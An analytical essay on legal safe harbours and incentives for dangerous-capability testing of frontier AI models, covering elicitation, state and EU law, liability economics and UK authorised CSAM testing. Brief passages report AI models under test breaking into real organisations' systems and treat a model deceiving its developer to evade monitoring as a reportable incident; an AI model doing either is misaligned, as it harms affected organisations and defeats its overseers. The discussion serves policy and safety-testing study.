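# Safe harbours and incentives for safety testing of frontier AI models

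## What is being tested, and what the law now requires

A safe harbour is a rule or promise that conduct meeting stated conditions will not bring a stated legal consequence. Governments have used safe harbours, reduced penalties and payments to get lenders, factory owners and airlines to look for their own faults. Lawyers and researchers now propose the same measures for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. The faults in these models are mostly abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model has such an ability.

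Developers largely decide which of these tests to run and how thoroughly, and a bad result can bring delays, expense and legal trouble. Legal measures in this area should therefore be judged by whether they lead to tests and fixes that would not otherwise have happened.

### How a dangerous-capability test works

Testers start by choosing a specific threat, because the question of whether someone could misuse a model is too broad to test. They might choose a criminal group with ordinary programming skills that wants to break into a hospital's network. They then work out the steps the group would have to take and which of those steps currently stops it. If the group is stopped because it can't find an unknown flaw in the hospital's software, testers measure the model's ability to find such flaws. A model that writes good attack code makes less difference if what the group lacks is money or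 patience.

Then the testers build tasks. They can't try a model on a real hospital, so they make a stand-in, such as a simulated network with planted weaknesses. The stand-ins in biology are less realistic. Testers set written questions about laboratory methods, have experts grade the model's plans, or compare how well volunteers do with the model and with an ordinary search engine, using a separate group for each.

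Testers next try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal is little evidence of whether the model could have done the work. Testers may therefore use a version without the training that produces refusals, connect it to tools, train it further on similar tasks, or let it try many times. If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. A tester who allows one attempt will badly underestimate how useful the model is to an attacker who can make twenty.

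The same arithmetic applies when every attempt fails. After ten failures in ten attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to about 1% takes roughly 300 failures in a row.

The testers compare what they find with a threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said it will act differently. Test scores rarely show directly whether a model has reached the threshold. A threshold might be "can carry out a whole intrusion against a defended network without expert help", and somebody has to judge whether a model that found 70% of the planted flaws could do that. The developer then acts on the comparison. It may add filters, limit who can use the model, delay release, or tighten security around the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output). It may also conclude that the result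 fell short of the threshold and go ahead as planned.

In red teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to make a system fail or misbehave. This overlaps with other kinds of testing. Red teamers often look for ways past a model's safeguards, while a capability test measures what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

### Who runs the tests

Developers run most of the safety tests. They have the model first and hold the versions without safeguards. Outside organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular test some models by agreement with the developer, which largely controls their access and time. Government bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release. The US arrangement that the president ordered in June 2026 is voluntary, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White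 House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Independent researchers usually test last, using the public version after release, sometimes under terms of service that forbid such testing.

Every stage of a test can be done thoroughly or with little effort. A developer that would rather not find a dangerous capability can pick a narrow threat, reuse an old set of questions, test the version of the model that refuses harmful requests, and allow only one attempt per task. It can then truthfully report that it found no evidence of such a capability, and a reader who sees only that statement cannot tell whether the search was thorough.

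### The legal exposure a test can create

Compensation claims are the most obvious legal risk. If a model later helps someone cause harm, the victims may sue, and a test record showing that the developer knew about the danger will help their case. A test can also cause harm directly, as when models under test in 2026 got into the systems of real organisations.

A test result can also lead to regulatory penalties. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety procedures. If those procedures require extra safeguards once a model passes a threshold, a developer with a test result over the threshold must add them or break the law. A developer that never ran the test breaks the law only if its procedures required the test.

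Some tests come close to criminal offences. Intrusion testing can become unauthorised access to a computer, and realistic weapons testing may involve materials or information that the law controls. Testing also creates records that a developer may be forced to disclose. In a lawsuit, the other side can usually demand relevant internal documents, and investigators can demand them without a lawsuit. Both will look for frank memoranda about a model's worst behaviour.

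Competition law becomes relevant when developers share results or agree on how to respond to them. If several companies find the same dangerous ability in their models and agree to hold them back, the agreement may look like a cartel restricting output. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

### Five things a state can do about testing

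A state can require testing, permit it, protect it, pay for it, or leave it alone.

Requiring a test is the most direct approach, but somebody has to specify the test, and the developer may do only the minimum needed to pass. Permission allows tests that the law would otherwise forbid, for example by licensing a laboratory to handle a controlled substance. It has no effect on a developer that could lawfully test but prefers not to. Protection limits the legal consequences of testing. The state might keep results out of court, reduce the fine for a problem that the developer reports, or give developers that pass a private audit a defence against injury claims, an idea in the original version of California SB 813. Protection reduces the legal risk of finding a problem, but it can also leave victims uncompensated and weaken the incentive to fix what is found. Payment covers the expense of testing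 but does not change the legal consequences of the results.

Leaving testing to developers is also a policy choice. They already have reasons to test, including protecting their reputation, keeping their customers and avoiding lawsuits after a disaster. Whether those reasons are strong enough is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a fault that annoys users next week and one that might contribute to a catastrophe years later.

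Existing laws combine these. Most also rely on a requirement to publish a testing policy and follow it, which is weaker than a requirement to test.

### What the law requires in December 2026

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Does it require testing? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Not expressly. Large developers must publish and follow their own framework | $1 million per violation |
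| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Not expressly. Same duty, with the framework "in detail" | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start 1 January 2028 | Not expressly. Same duty, plus a yearly independent audit of compliance | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
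| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Duties since 2 August 2025; power to fine since 2 August 2026 | Yes. Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Large parts of the three American texts match almost word for word. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the main duties on any "large frontier developer", defined as one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition is limited to harm from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or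 a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Older descriptions of the New York law can mislead. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives it a threshold of 100 people and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, but neither figure appears in the rewritten text that Assembly Member Alex Bores introduced in January 2026 (New York State Assembly, 2026). The rewrite also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). California's law took effect at the start of 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) had announced.

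Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies as a result, and its use of outside assessors. When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under the framework, their results, and how far outside assessors took part.

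The statute does not require developers to run any particular test or to test to a particular depth. It arguably requires some assessment, since it defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. But the developer chooses the threat to test for, the tasks to use, the amount of effort and the threshold. It also writes its own criteria for when it has changed a model enough to require a new report.

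This gives developers an awkward incentive to keep their promises vague, and a cautious lawyer would advise them to do so. One developer might promise forty intrusion exercises before each release, with safeguards switched off, while another promises to assess cyber risk by methods it considers appropriate. If both then run ten exercises, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not. New York's requirement of detail counters this incentive. The new office in the state's Department of Financial Services could also counter it through its power to consider further reporting and publication requirements, though that depends on how the office uses the power.

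There is still a respectable case for regulating this way. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench methods that do not work and late ones may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime from the companies that hold most of the expertise. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules. Both arguments seem sound, since a statute that fixed a list of tests in 2025 would probably look dated by now, but they assume that developers will generate the evidence.

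The penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies that might pay them. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. In California and New York, the penalty clauses apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also publish basic transparency reports and report serious incidents. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. New York's law does not create a right for private parties to sue over violations. Neither law protects a developer from claims under other law, so an injured person can still bring an ordinary lawsuit.

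Illinois adds a check on whether developers keep their promises. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted materials, reports whether the developer has substantially complied, and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days.

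Such an auditor should catch a company that promised forty exercises and ran ten, but the Act gives the auditor little ground to object that a company promised too few. Even so, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have together set a de facto national standard, because developers operate in all of them.

The European Union's AI Act differs in kind from the American laws in its testing requirements. Article 55 obliges providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure.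 Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups portions of the Act with the California and New York laws as rules under which developers assess and disclose, which is fair as a broad description but omits the difference in testing requirements.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer cannot comply merely by keeping a modest promise. It can still dispute what the state of the art requires, and it may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until harmonised standards exist. The fines are also much larger, with a ceiling of €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover.

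The state laws give testing some modest protection. Giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so it does not trigger the duty to publish a transparency report. If a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, that can be a reportable "critical safety incident", unless the deception occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without that exception, a developer that tested for deception would have to report every sufficiently dangerous example it elicited. California also exempts incident reports and assessments of internal-use risk from its public records law, so journalists and competitors cannot get them through records requests. A plaintiff can still seek the developer's own files in a lawsuit.

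### Whether federal law overrides the states

No federal statute had displaced these laws by 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. Attempts to override state laws have been frequent. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports two more attempts, a White House legislative framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, neither of which is a statute.

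The federal government has a voluntary accord instead of legislation. The president and six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the one-page accord sets out internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. The signatories said only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

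Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning incident reporting, outside audits or risk disclosure. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would instead set a federal minimum standard and let more protective state laws stand. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. Under her version, the Illinois audit requirement would presumably survive unless Congress enacted something at least as strict. Under the July wording, its survival might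 depend on whether an obligation enacted in 2026 but not binding until 2028 counts as "new".

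## Why a developer might prefer not to test

The American state laws let each developer decide how deeply to test, so they depend on developers wanting to know what their models can do. Developers often want to know, because a fault is usually cheaper to repair before release than after a disaster. But a test can leave a company worse off than if it had stayed ignorant, and economists have a fairly well-developed theory of when that happens.

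In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), the economist Steven Shavell asked whether legal liability gives people enough reason to find out how dangerous their activities are. He found that it does under strict liability, which makes whoever causes an accident pay for it however careful they were. The injurer bears the whole loss, and so gains from any information that reduces the loss by more than the information costs. Negligence makes injurers pay only if they took too little care. Whether this gives them enough reason to investigate depends on whether courts look only at their precautions or also at their decision to stay uninformed, according to the summary of Shavell's work in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014). Negligence is the more common rule, and the law keeps strict liability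 mainly for especially dangerous activities (Shavell, *Liability for Accidents*, 2008).

### A worked example

Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a new model contains a hazard. Left unfixed, the hazard does $500 million of harm. A fix costs $30 million and reduces the harm to $100 million. A test costs $5 million and is always accurate. The table shows the average combined cost of each option to the developer and the victims.

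| What the developer does | Calculation ($ million) | Expected social cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 × 500 | 50 |
| Installs the fix without testing | 30 + 0.1 × 100 | 40 |
| Tests, and installs the fix if the hazard is there | 5 + 0.1 × (30 + 100) | 18 |

Testing is by far the best option because, in nine cases out of ten, it saves the cost of an unnecessary fix. A developer that must pay for all the harm bears these same costs, so it will test.

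A developer that never tested might escape paying, because the victims may be unable to prove that it should have known about the hazard or that the model caused their loss. Let *q* be the probability that an untested developer ends up liable. Doing nothing then costs it $50*q* million on average. Testing still costs it $18 million, if the test record ensures that it pays for whatever harm remains after the fix. It will therefore test only if *q* is above 0.36. (Installing the fix without testing is never better, because it costs at least $30 million.) A developer that puts *q* at 0.3 will not test, although testing would save society $32 million on average.

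A legislature could respond with a liability shield, a rule that blocks claims for harm that remains after a reasonable fix. The shield removes $10 million of expected compensation from the cost of testing, leaving $8 million, so the developer now tests whenever *q* is above 0.16. This changes the developer's behaviour only if *q* lies between 0.16 and 0.36. Below that range the developer still does not test, and above it the developer would have tested anyway, so the shield only saves it compensation that victims would otherwise have received.

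Within the range, victims gain from the shield even though they lose their claim to compensation. If *q* is 0.3 and there is no shield, they suffer $50 million of expected harm and recover $15 million, leaving $35 million uncompensated. With the shield they recover nothing, but their expected harm is only $10 million. Whether a shield is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on *q*, which is hard to estimate for frontier models.

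The example probably overstates the shield's effect, because it assumes that a developer which tests and fixes always pays for the remaining harm. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care should owe nothing. Let *r* be the probability that a court makes it pay anyway. Testing then costs 8 + 10*r*, and the developer tests when *q* is above 0.16 + 0.2*r*. If *r* is 0.3, the shield lowers the threshold from 0.22 to 0.16, a much smaller reduction than in the example. Such a shield helps most where careful developers cannot rely on the courts to recognise their care.

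A limit on what the developer can lose has a worse effect. Suppose it can lose at most $60 million, because a statute caps its liability or because it has no more money, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. If it ignores a known hazard, it pays $60 million. If it installs the fix, it spends $30 million and still owes $60 million, since the remaining $100 million of harm is also above the cap. It will not install the fix, so even a free test has no value to it. The cap would have to exceed $130 million before the developer would fix a known hazard, and $180 million before it would pay for the test.

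This depends on what the fix does. If the remaining $100 million represents a one in five chance of the full $500 million disaster, which is probably closer to how catastrophic AI risks work, the fix reduces the developer's expected payment from $60 million to $12 million, and the developer would install it. But the developer still would not pay for the test, which costs $5 million and saves it $1.8 million.

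The example uses a low cap, but the problem is realistic for very large harms. A company with revenue just above the state laws' $500 million threshold could be unable to pay for a catastrophe that causes $1 billion in property damage.

Insurance can also reduce the value to a firm of knowing its own risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle point out that an insured firm without this knowledge can pay a premium that reflects the average risk. If it tests, it may learn that its risk is high and then face either a higher premium or a costly repair. A cautious firm may prefer the steady average cost and turn down even a free test. This matters most when a test would save little. In the example, a test saves so much that only an extremely cautious firm would refuse it. Insurers can also restore some of the incentive to test by charging firms more after bad losses.

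### What the law treats a developer as knowing

*q* depends partly on constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to a party that should have found something out, whether or not it did. If courts applied this idea reliably, a developer could gain little by staying ignorant.

Suppose the chance of a hazard is one in twenty instead of one in ten. Installing the fix without a test would then cost $30 million and prevent $20 million of expected harm, so a court could hardly call the developer careless for leaving it out. If the court asks only whether the developer took sensible precautions given what it knew, a developer that doesn't test owes nothing and has no reason to test. Yet testing would reduce the expected social cost from $25 million to $11.5 million. If the court also asks whether the developer should have tested, a developer that doesn't test can expect to pay the full $25 million,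 so it will test.

American product law does take account of what a seller should have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) quotes the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American case law, under which sellers must warn of dangers they know about and of those they should know about through "reasonable, developed human skill and foresight". California's appeal courts have enforced this to some extent. In a case about a medical device, the court counted long-term animal studies as part of state-of-the-art testing. In a case about tampons and toxic shock syndrome, the court also counted follow-up studies after customers complained.

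It is harder to say what a frontier developer should have known. Two competent teams can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions if one gives it many more attempts. A court would probably look at what other developers do. That helps victims if one company lags behind the rest, and the frameworks and test summaries developers now publish should make such a company easier to identify.

Industry custom is a much less useful standard for judging a developer's testing if the whole industry tests lightly. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, argues that courts should look beyond custom for this reason. A precaution may be worth its cost and still go unused, because no single firm gains enough from finding out whether it is worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to research on new testing methods, since competitors share the benefits.

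### Evidence from the chemical industry

Wagner's article is the fullest account of an industry that may have chosen ignorance, and it identifies a problem that constructive knowledge does not solve. Victims have to show that the manufacturer should have known of the danger and also that the product caused their injury. For a chemical that may cause cancer decades later, they need scientific studies to prove causation. The manufacturer is in the best position to run those studies, and if it runs none, the victims usually have no case, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

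She pairs this immunity with a "penalty for knowledge". A manufacturer that runs the studies may produce the evidence victims need, and it cannot count on getting credit for having run them. Some courts give a complete defence to a company whose research was state of the art when it sold the product. Others do not, and plaintiffs often have some choice of court. Even where the defence exists, a jury may decide that a serious research programme fell slightly short of that standard. In the worked example, a high *r* represents the penalty and a low *q* represents the immunity.

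The causation problem also limits Shavell's more optimistic result. Wagner objects that strict liability makes companies seek the right amount of information only if victims can prove their cases with evidence from another source. When they can't, a company that did not test escapes liability even under a strict liability rule. This seems right, so replacing negligence with strict liability would not be enough to make ignorance unprofitable.

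The chemical industry did little testing. Wagner relies on a 1984 study by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The study estimated that there was no toxicity information for about 80% of the roughly 48,500 unregulated chemicals in commerce. Companies generally have to test pesticides and drugs before selling them, and the figures for these groups were lower, at 38% for pesticides and their ingredients and 25% for drugs and the substances mixed with them.

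It is less clear how much of this is due to liability. Testing a chemical for its ability to cause cancer cost $2 million to $4 million by the mid-1990s. Customers assumed products were safe whether or not anyone had tested them, and competitors could use the results for free. A manufacturer with no fear of lawsuits might have skipped the tests for those reasons alone. The Council also found that chemicals made in large quantities had received no more testing than the rest. That suggests liability was not encouraging companies to test, since a widely sold chemical can injure more people, but it is weaker evidence that liability was discouraging them. Wagner says only that the legal rules were partly responsible, and she notes that nobody had measured their effect on testing for delayed harms.

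Causation should often be easier to prove for AI than for chemicals. Wagner limits her argument to delayed harms that could have many causes, and says it may not apply when an injury appears at once. If a model breaks into a hospital's network by itself, the damage is visible within days and the developer may have logs of what the model did. Outsiders can also test a public model in weeks, while an animal study of a chemical takes years.

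Cases in which a model only helps a person cause harm look more like the chemical cases. If a criminal group builds a weapon with a model's help, the victims may have to show that the group would have failed without it. A dangerous-capability test measures this. If the developer has not run one, the victims must attempt the experiment themselves, perhaps years later on a model that the developer has withdrawn, and without the version that lacks safeguards. Wagner (2023) argues in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that many corporations have delayed or reduced their legal responsibility by controlling the research that liability depends on.

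### When a company must publish what it finds

Requiring developers to publish their safety test results can lead them to produce fewer results. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) modelled firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products do, and buyers who cannot tell whether a silent firm found bad results or never investigated.

Suppose that half of all products are dangerous, and that a product earns $100 million if buyers know it is safe, $20 million if they know it is dangerous, and $60 million if they don't know either way. If the law makes firms publish whatever they learn, a firm that tests has an equal chance of earning $100 million or $20 million. The average is $60 million, the same as it would earn without testing, so the firm won't pay for a test.

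Now suppose that firms can keep bad results to themselves and that 40% of them test. The silent firms will be a mixture of those that never tested and those that found something bad, and five in eight of them will have dangerous products. Buyers allow for this, so a silent firm earns $50 million. A firm that tests earns $100 million if the result is good and $50 million if it is bad, an average of $75 million. A test is now worth up to $25 million to a firm, partly because the firm can hide a bad result and partly because buyers are suspicious of firms that disclose nothing.

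In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a test still has some value to a firm that must disclose the result, because the firm can adjust its price to what it learns. But firms always test less than they would if disclosure were voluntary. In the simple case where demand falls linearly with price, a test under compulsory disclosure is worth half as much to the firm as to society.

Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing than compulsory disclosure, but it lets firms hide their worst results from buyers. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either policy can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which is. The result is the same under negligence. Under strict liability the two policies are equivalent, because buyers expect full compensation and so do not need to care how risky a product is.

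California's SB 53 resembles their compulsory regime because it requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but lets them decide how much to test. Their result is therefore a reason to worry about SB 53, though some of their assumptions fit frontier AI badly.

The theory's most important limitation is that it assumes the harm falls on the people who buy the product, whereas a catastrophe involving AI would mostly injure other people. A business that uses a model to write software loses little by learning that the model could also help someone build a weapon, and it may even be attracted to a model that is good at finding security flaws. Bad results would therefore reduce sales less than the theory assumes, and more of the developer's reluctance to test would come from concern about regulators, lawsuits and public opinion.

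Developers also start with more information than the firms in the basic model. A company whose last AI model nearly crossed a threshold has good reason to expect problems with the next one. Polinsky and Shavell note that when firms have such expectations, buyers will take a decision not to test as a sign of above-average risk. So a law that makes it obvious when a developer has not tested could restore some of the incentive to test that compulsory publication removes. Compelled disclosure of test records in a lawsuit similarly discourages testing, because it too makes bad results harder to keep private.

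### Other costs of knowing

Punitive damages are extra damages that some courts can award to punish especially bad conduct, such as consciously disregarding a known danger. They make it more expensive for a developer to know about a hazard. If the developer in the worked example finds the hazard, installs the fix and releases the model, it knows about the $100 million of harm that remains. If it expected to pay double for that harm, testing would cost it $28 million, and it would test only if *q* were above 0.56.

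That may exaggerate the danger for a developer that makes a serious repair, because a jury has less reason to punish it. A developer has most to fear if it finds a hazard it cannot fix at an acceptable cost, because it must then withhold the model or release it with a record showing that it knew about the hazard. Punitive damages therefore discourage testing most where a company suspects that it could not repair what it finds.

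A test report that identifies a danger also makes it difficult for a company to argue that it had no duty to warn, although the duty can legally apply even to dangers the company only should have known about. A warning may reduce sales, and for some AI hazards it may reveal to criminals what the model can do, so the developer can face criticism whether or not it issues one.

The largest cost of a bad test result may come from the developer's own rules. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a model's success on the test tasks triggers a step such as withholding the model or pausing training until the developer has dealt with the risk. A company that would lose months of revenue by taking that step has a strong reason to avoid tests that could require it.

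If finding the hazard delays the release and costs the developer another $100 million on top of the fix, testing then costs it $28 million on average, which again raises the *q* at which it tests to 0.56. If the delay costs more than $220 million, even a developer certain to pay for every injury would do better to install the $30 million fix without testing, as long as installing it did not cause the same delay.

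A threshold changes what developers do only if crossing it has consequences they want to avoid, so this disincentive cannot be removed altogether. Legal protection does not remove most of it either, because a safe harbour that waives a $1 million fine does not prevent a long delay to an important model, which could cost hundreds of times as much. A developer might be more willing to test if it could limit the model's use, or add safeguards while continuing to sell it, instead of having to stop completely.

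The developer can also test badly, which is cheaper for it than refusing to test. If *q* is 0.5, doing nothing costs the developer $25 million and a thorough test costs it $18 million. A weak test costs $1 million to run and finds the hazard only one time in five. But if the test finds nothing, the developer can show a court that it looked, and its chance of being liable falls to 0.1. The developer's expected cost is then 1 + 0.1 × (0.2 × 130 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 500), or $7.6 million. The expected cost to society is $43.6 million, hardly better than with no test. A legal rule that rewards testing regardless of quality could therefore lead developers to replace good tests with bad ones.

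Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would make weak testing less attractive, although it was meant for a different purpose. They want developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including that testers have drawn out the model's full ability, and to stop development if the justification is inadequate. A company would then gain little from a clean result that it could not defend. But they also think that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. If applied strictly, their rule might stop careful companies along with careless ones, and careful companies would again lack a reason to spend more on testing.

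### Reasons to test anyway

Developers do test, and did before any American state required them to publish a testing policy. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes several commercial reasons for safety work in general. A good reputation helps a company attract customers and skilled staff, and safety work makes an embarrassing accident less likely. Safety work can also help a company comply with regulation, and some of it makes the product more useful.

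AI developers may have a stronger commercial motive to test for dangerous capabilities than chemical companies have to test for toxicity. Customers won't pay for anything a chemical company learns from a toxicity test, but security teams want to buy a model's ability to find flaws in software. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to measure that ability, even if they would rather not know how an attacker might use it. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon has less of a market, though tests of general skill in biology may reveal part of it.

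A developer's staff may also influence whether it tests. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive in the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, but they left such values out of their analysis because commercial pressure might weaken them. Wagner cites an older study of nine manufacturers by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who concluded that management's commitment had the greatest influence on the amount and quality of a firm's safety research. But they also found that companies divided design work among so many departments that officials could wrongly assume someone else had tested the product.

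Liability can itself be a reason to test, as it is in the worked example whenever *q* is high. A company that released a powerful model with no serious testing would look reckless after a disaster, and a court might well decide that it should have known of the danger. The threat of liability is most credible for well-known dangers such as cyberattacks. It gives a company less reason to test for unfamiliar dangers, to test in depth, or to test for harm so large that the company could never pay for it.

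### Whether legal fear has weakened AI testing

The economic models and Wagner's work on chemicals give good reasons to expect that legal exposure discourages some tests, but they don't measure what AI developers do or estimate how many tests are affected, or which ones. It is plausible that legal exposure has already discouraged some testing in AI, but the evidence for this is indirect.

Counts of published research can't show whether fear of lawsuits discourages testing. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and classed nine of them as safety evaluations. But companies run many tests that they never publish, and a low count could result from lack of time or the wish to keep methods secret rather than fear of lawsuits. The period also ended before any of the American state laws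 took effect.

Better evidence would separate legal fear from those other explanations. It could come from developers changing how thoroughly they test after a court ruling or a new legal protection, while costs and release schedules stayed the same. It could also come from internal records showing that a company dropped or narrowed a test on legal advice. Researchers could also compare tests for different hazards. Legal fear should discourage tests for hazards that would lead to large claims more than equally expensive tests for faults that would lead to none, whereas a shortage of time or money should affect both.

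Hemel's explanation for missing precautions does not involve fear of lawsuits, and this affects which policies would work. If a developer skips a test because it would pay the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefit, protection from lawsuits will not persuade it to run the test, but a subsidy or a requirement might.

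## Permission to run tests the law would otherwise forbid

Most reasons for avoiding a test concern its result, but running a few tests can itself be a crime. The clearest example is testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material. A tester shows that it can by getting it to produce such an image, which is usually illegal to make and to keep. Intrusion tests can raise a similar problem under computer-misuse law, though using a simulated network mostly avoids it.

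A criminal prohibition can stop a developer from testing even when the threat of lawsuits gives it a reason to test. In the worked example, a developer that is certain to pay for any harm saves $22 million on average by testing the fix instead of installing it untested. If the expected legal cost of running the test is higher than that, the developer won't run it, however strict its liability is. Few companies would try to put a price on the risk that their engineers go to prison. Permission can therefore lead to tests that no amount of liability would, provided that the prohibition was what stopped them.

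### What a tester can learn without breaking the law

Developers can do some of this testing lawfully by checking a model's abilities separately. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes an approach from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. Thorn suggests that a model that can draw a child and can draw a naked adult can combine the two. A tester can check each ability without making an illegal image, and a developer can then try to remove one of them, for instance by filtering the training data.

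How well such filtering works is uncertain. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that her team had automatically filtered about 94% of the material for one concept, such as images of children, out of a model's training data. The model could still draw a child wearing glasses. The result is preliminary and the picture was harmless, but it suggests that developers who filter their training data still need to test the finished model.

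Checking separate abilities is also a poor way to find out whether a model's safeguards would stop a determined person. To learn that, someone has to attack the safeguards many times. If they fail one time in twenty, 300 attempts will produce about 15 illegal images.

The industry body Tech Coalition points out in *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* that a company may find more bad outputs because it has tested more widely or improved its detection. A law that treated each image as a separate offence would expose the most thorough testers to the most charges.

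### The UK's authorised testers

According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), UK law blocked companies from testing whether a model could produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent, or left them at significant legal risk if they did. Developers therefore could not find out when a safeguard failed or check whether a fix had worked. In November 2025 the government tabled amendments to its Crime and Policing Bill to deal with this problem. A minister told the House of Lords that public safety organisations ran the same legal risk, as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records.

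The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026. Section 111 allows the Secretary of State to make regulations giving a defence to people authorised to test technology. This power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects no tester until Parliament has approved the regulations in draft and the Secretary of State has then authorised that tester. DIGIT, a technology news site, was therefore premature when it reported in 2025 that the government had "approved" charities and technology firms to do the testing.

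The Act lets the Secretary of State choose the testers. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025) names the technology industry and child protection charities as the intended users. The UK government also wants the power to authorise staff in the Home Office or another department, which would presumably include the AI Security Institute. Parliament does not vote on individual authorisations. The government prefers this because the list of testers may need to change quickly, but it also means that ministers decide whether to authorise an independent critic of the industry.

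The regulations under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* may attach conditions to an authorisation and allow the Secretary of State to suspend or withdraw it. They may also charge testers fees to cover the scheme's cost and make breaching a condition a crime punishable by a fine. The government has called the likely conditions technical but has not set them out. They could reasonably cover who sees the images, where testers store them and when testers must destroy them. These details may affect whether companies use the scheme, since a firm that needs approval for every new model or method could find it too slow for testing during development.

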